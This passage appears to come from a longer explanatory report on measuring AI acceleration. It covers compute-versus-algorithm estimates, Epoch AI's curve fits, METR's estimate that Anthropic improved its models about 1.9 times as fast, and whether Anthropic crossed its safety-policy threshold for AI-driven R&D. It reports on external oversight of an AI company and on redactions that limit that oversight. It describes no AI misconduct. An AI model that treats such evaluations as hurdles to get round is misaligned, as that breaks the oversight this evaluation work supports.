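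An index also combines better methods with greater spending. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues use a second equation:

C = k·ln(F) + b

F is the computing power used in training, k is the gain in capability from more of it, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average across three families of Llama models, which were used because the models in each family share a training method and differ mainly in size. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

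The result depends heavily on k. One of the three families implied a fall of about 4-fold a year and another about 20-fold. The full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

At the central estimate, better algorithms supply about 0.30 of the index's yearly gain of 0.55 units, and more computing power supplies the other 0.25. If the index's growth rate doubled while the growth in computing power stayed the same, algorithms would have to contribute 0.85 units a year, or 2.9 times as much as before. A series that recorded only algorithmic efficiency would therefore show a larger change than the index. Cotra reaches a similar figure, 2.5 to 3 times, by a separate argument about Anthropic.

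### How soon an acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which capabilities suddenly started to improve two, four or eight times as fast. The method fitted two connected lines to the estimated capabilities of the best models, with the break date determined by the fit, and reported an acceleration if the second line was sufficiently steeper. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of improvement within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which grew about fourfold on average when noise rose from half the baseline level to four times that level.

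Two or three months is far shorter than the 3.6 years calculated for prices, largely because the simulation treats noise as scatter around a line rather than as a random walk, and frequent data help a great deal against scatter. Real AI progress probably has both kinds of noise, since an error in one model's score affects only that model, while a new training method benefits every later model.

The method also produced many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. If an observer initially thought there was a 10% chance that progress had sped up, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 23%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend the method for deciding what to investigate, and suggest that more formal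 sequential tests might do better.

There are also few independent observations, even with many models on the market. In a table from Epoch AI, only seven models without extended reasoning set a record on the ECI between May 2024 and the end of February 2025. One of them, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 134.3, with an interval from 129.9 to 138.7. The record rose by about 17 points a year between May 2024 and November 2025, so that interval spans roughly half a year of progress.

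### The acceleration of 2024

The method of Ho and colleagues, applied to real scores, finds a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 after it. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold increase they required for an alarm. A separate analysis by Epoch AI also finds a 90% acceleration in the ECI in April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes people.

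Epoch AI's April 2026 study compared eight curves by how well each would have predicted later progress from past progress. One was a straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. A third was a line with at most one break, with BIC used to decide whether to include the break. The other five steepened continuously, and the most extreme of them, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a definite date.

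The researchers judged the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and used it to predict all later scores. They then added one observation, fitted the curves again, and repeated this to the end of the record. The main measure was the typical error over the six months after each fit. Testing the curves on later data guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits the past well but forecasts badly, as hindcasting does for cost curves.

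| Metric | What it measures | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | General capability, from many benchmarks | Accelerating |
| METR time horizon, in logarithms | Length of tasks that a model can complete | Accelerating |
| Combined mathematics index | Results on several mathematics tests | Accelerating |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine learning problems | One straight line |

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models performed best across the three metrics that accelerated, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep. On any one metric, several of the steepening curves performed about as well. The choice affects forecasts because the two lines imply a constant new pace, while the steepening curves imply that progress will keep speeding up.

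Epoch AI checked the result by dropping observations and by preparing the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held. It describes the ranking of the curves as approximate, not as a formal test. The six-month forecasts overlap, so there are fewer independent trials than forecasts. Fitting the pair of lines also requires knowing that reasoning models belong in a separate group, which an observer could have known only after companies began to release them.

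WeirdML may be the exception because it allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not focused their training on. But this series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to find a break in it.

AI progress did accelerate in 2024 on several measures, but this is weak evidence that AI was speeding up research. At about the same time, companies adopted a new way of training models, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training rewards the ones that work. This method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and those subjects dominate the three metrics that accelerated. During the same months, companies also began to let models use more computing power for each answer. Together, these changes can explain the faster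 trend without any contribution from AI to the research itself.

A record that combines companies can accelerate even when no company does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows this with revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so growth in the total rose toward tenfold because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Similarly, the best score on an index starts rising faster whenever a faster-improving company overtakes a slower one.

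### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic avoids some of these problems because it follows one company and draws on internal records. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called AECI, and gave METR the scores of models it had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could place these models on the same timeline as public ones by using the day most employees gained access.

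In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the public models alone are compatible with a level shift, meaning a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared and an unchanged pace otherwise. Including the newer, unreleased internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a lasting change of slope more plausible. Anyone relying on public releases would have had weaker evidence, and would have had it later.

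The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. This is the problem of unequal index points. Suppose the best score rises by 10 points a year up to 130, and then by 19 points in the next year. If a point above 130 represents only 60% as much progress as a point below it, those 19 points are equivalent to 11.4 of the earlier ones, and the acceleration is 1.14 instead of 1.9.

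The estimate also depends on the baseline, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Anthropic also improved relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes any later pace look faster. Measurements of memory chips in the 1990s had the same problem, since the size of the acceleration depended mostly on which earlier years an analyst chose.

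AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion was more limited. Most of its team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It based its judgment on the index and other evidence, some of which is not public.

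### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR had internal data on training compute, so it could rule out with some confidence that faster growth in compute had made the index accelerate. If capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, then compute that grows by the same factor each year adds the same number of points each year. Compute could therefore make the index accelerate only if its growth sped up.

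A rough calculation from the industry-wide figures of Ho and colleagues suggests that computing power must grow about 4.5-fold a year to add 0.25 units of capability annually. By the same calculation, it would have to grow more than 80-fold a year to make the whole index rise 1.9 times as fast if nothing else sped up.

Other explanations were harder to exclude. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more with AI. Another thought that hiring was probably the largest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers little weight because people had answered quickly and without much thought.

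From evidence of this kind, METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress was twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR lacked decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. The 80% figure is therefore an informed guess by people with unusual access rather than the result of a statistical test.

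Readers can't retrace the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the report, removed most of what METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful, because algorithmic efficiency should change more than the index does. Publishing everything might still not have settled the question, since METR writes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations.

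Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

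Estimates of how much faster researchers work are sometimes quoted alongside these figures, but they measure researchers' productivity, not the pace of AI progress. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally in the search for better algorithms. Labor then has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speedup, so making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast requires researchers to be four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten to allow for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concludes that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the code was as good and as concise as before.

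The most direct challenge to the 80% concerns a kind of computing power that METR's argument about training does not cover. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If AI made the researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to buy more of this computing power as well. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

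(research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If the pace of AI progress has doubled while R&D compute stayed on its old trend, AI must have raised effective labor 3.5-fold. If labor and compute instead rose in the same proportion, each only had to double. The extra labor alone would then have raised the pace of progress by 46%, so AI would account for a little less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli also estimates AI's share at below 50%.

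METR and Tadepalli disagree partly about what to count as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought more computing power only because AI had made each experiment easier to run, the purchase was an indirect effect of AI, and METR's higher share may be a fair description. If the company would have bought it anyway, Tadepalli's share is closer. His division is more useful to somebody who wants to slow the acceleration, because regulators can limit the computing power used for research more easily than the help that researchers get from AI.

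### A threshold of two

Anthropic's safety policy has a decision rule for this kind of acceleration. The rule is triggered if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Using the fastest earlier rate is sensible because the acceleration of 2024, which probably came from a new training method, then raises the baseline and can't trigger the rule. If the company had used the slower years before 2024 as the baseline, it would have counted gains from the new training method together with gains from AI's help with research.

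But as Cotra summarizes it, the rule doesn't specify a level of confidence, and the data are so noisy that the result depends on which level is chosen. The best estimate from AECI, 1.9, is just below the threshold of 2. The 95% interval includes 2, so an evaluator would report a crossing if they wanted to be sure of not missing one, but not if they wanted proof. Reading the interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the rate had at least doubled. That figure ignores the doubts about the scale and the baseline, as well as the other evidence METR saw.

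Anthropic's earlier statements show how much can depend on a small difference near the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) covered the company's August risk report, which said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products. The report also said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

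METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized the company's February report for not adequately supporting its conclusion. That report relied on a small staff survey and did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

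Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, had also predicted a smaller speedup for 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. The document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 in late September put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic amended its securities filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based that judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The word "expects" in the policy allowed the company to act before the measured rate was clearly above 2.
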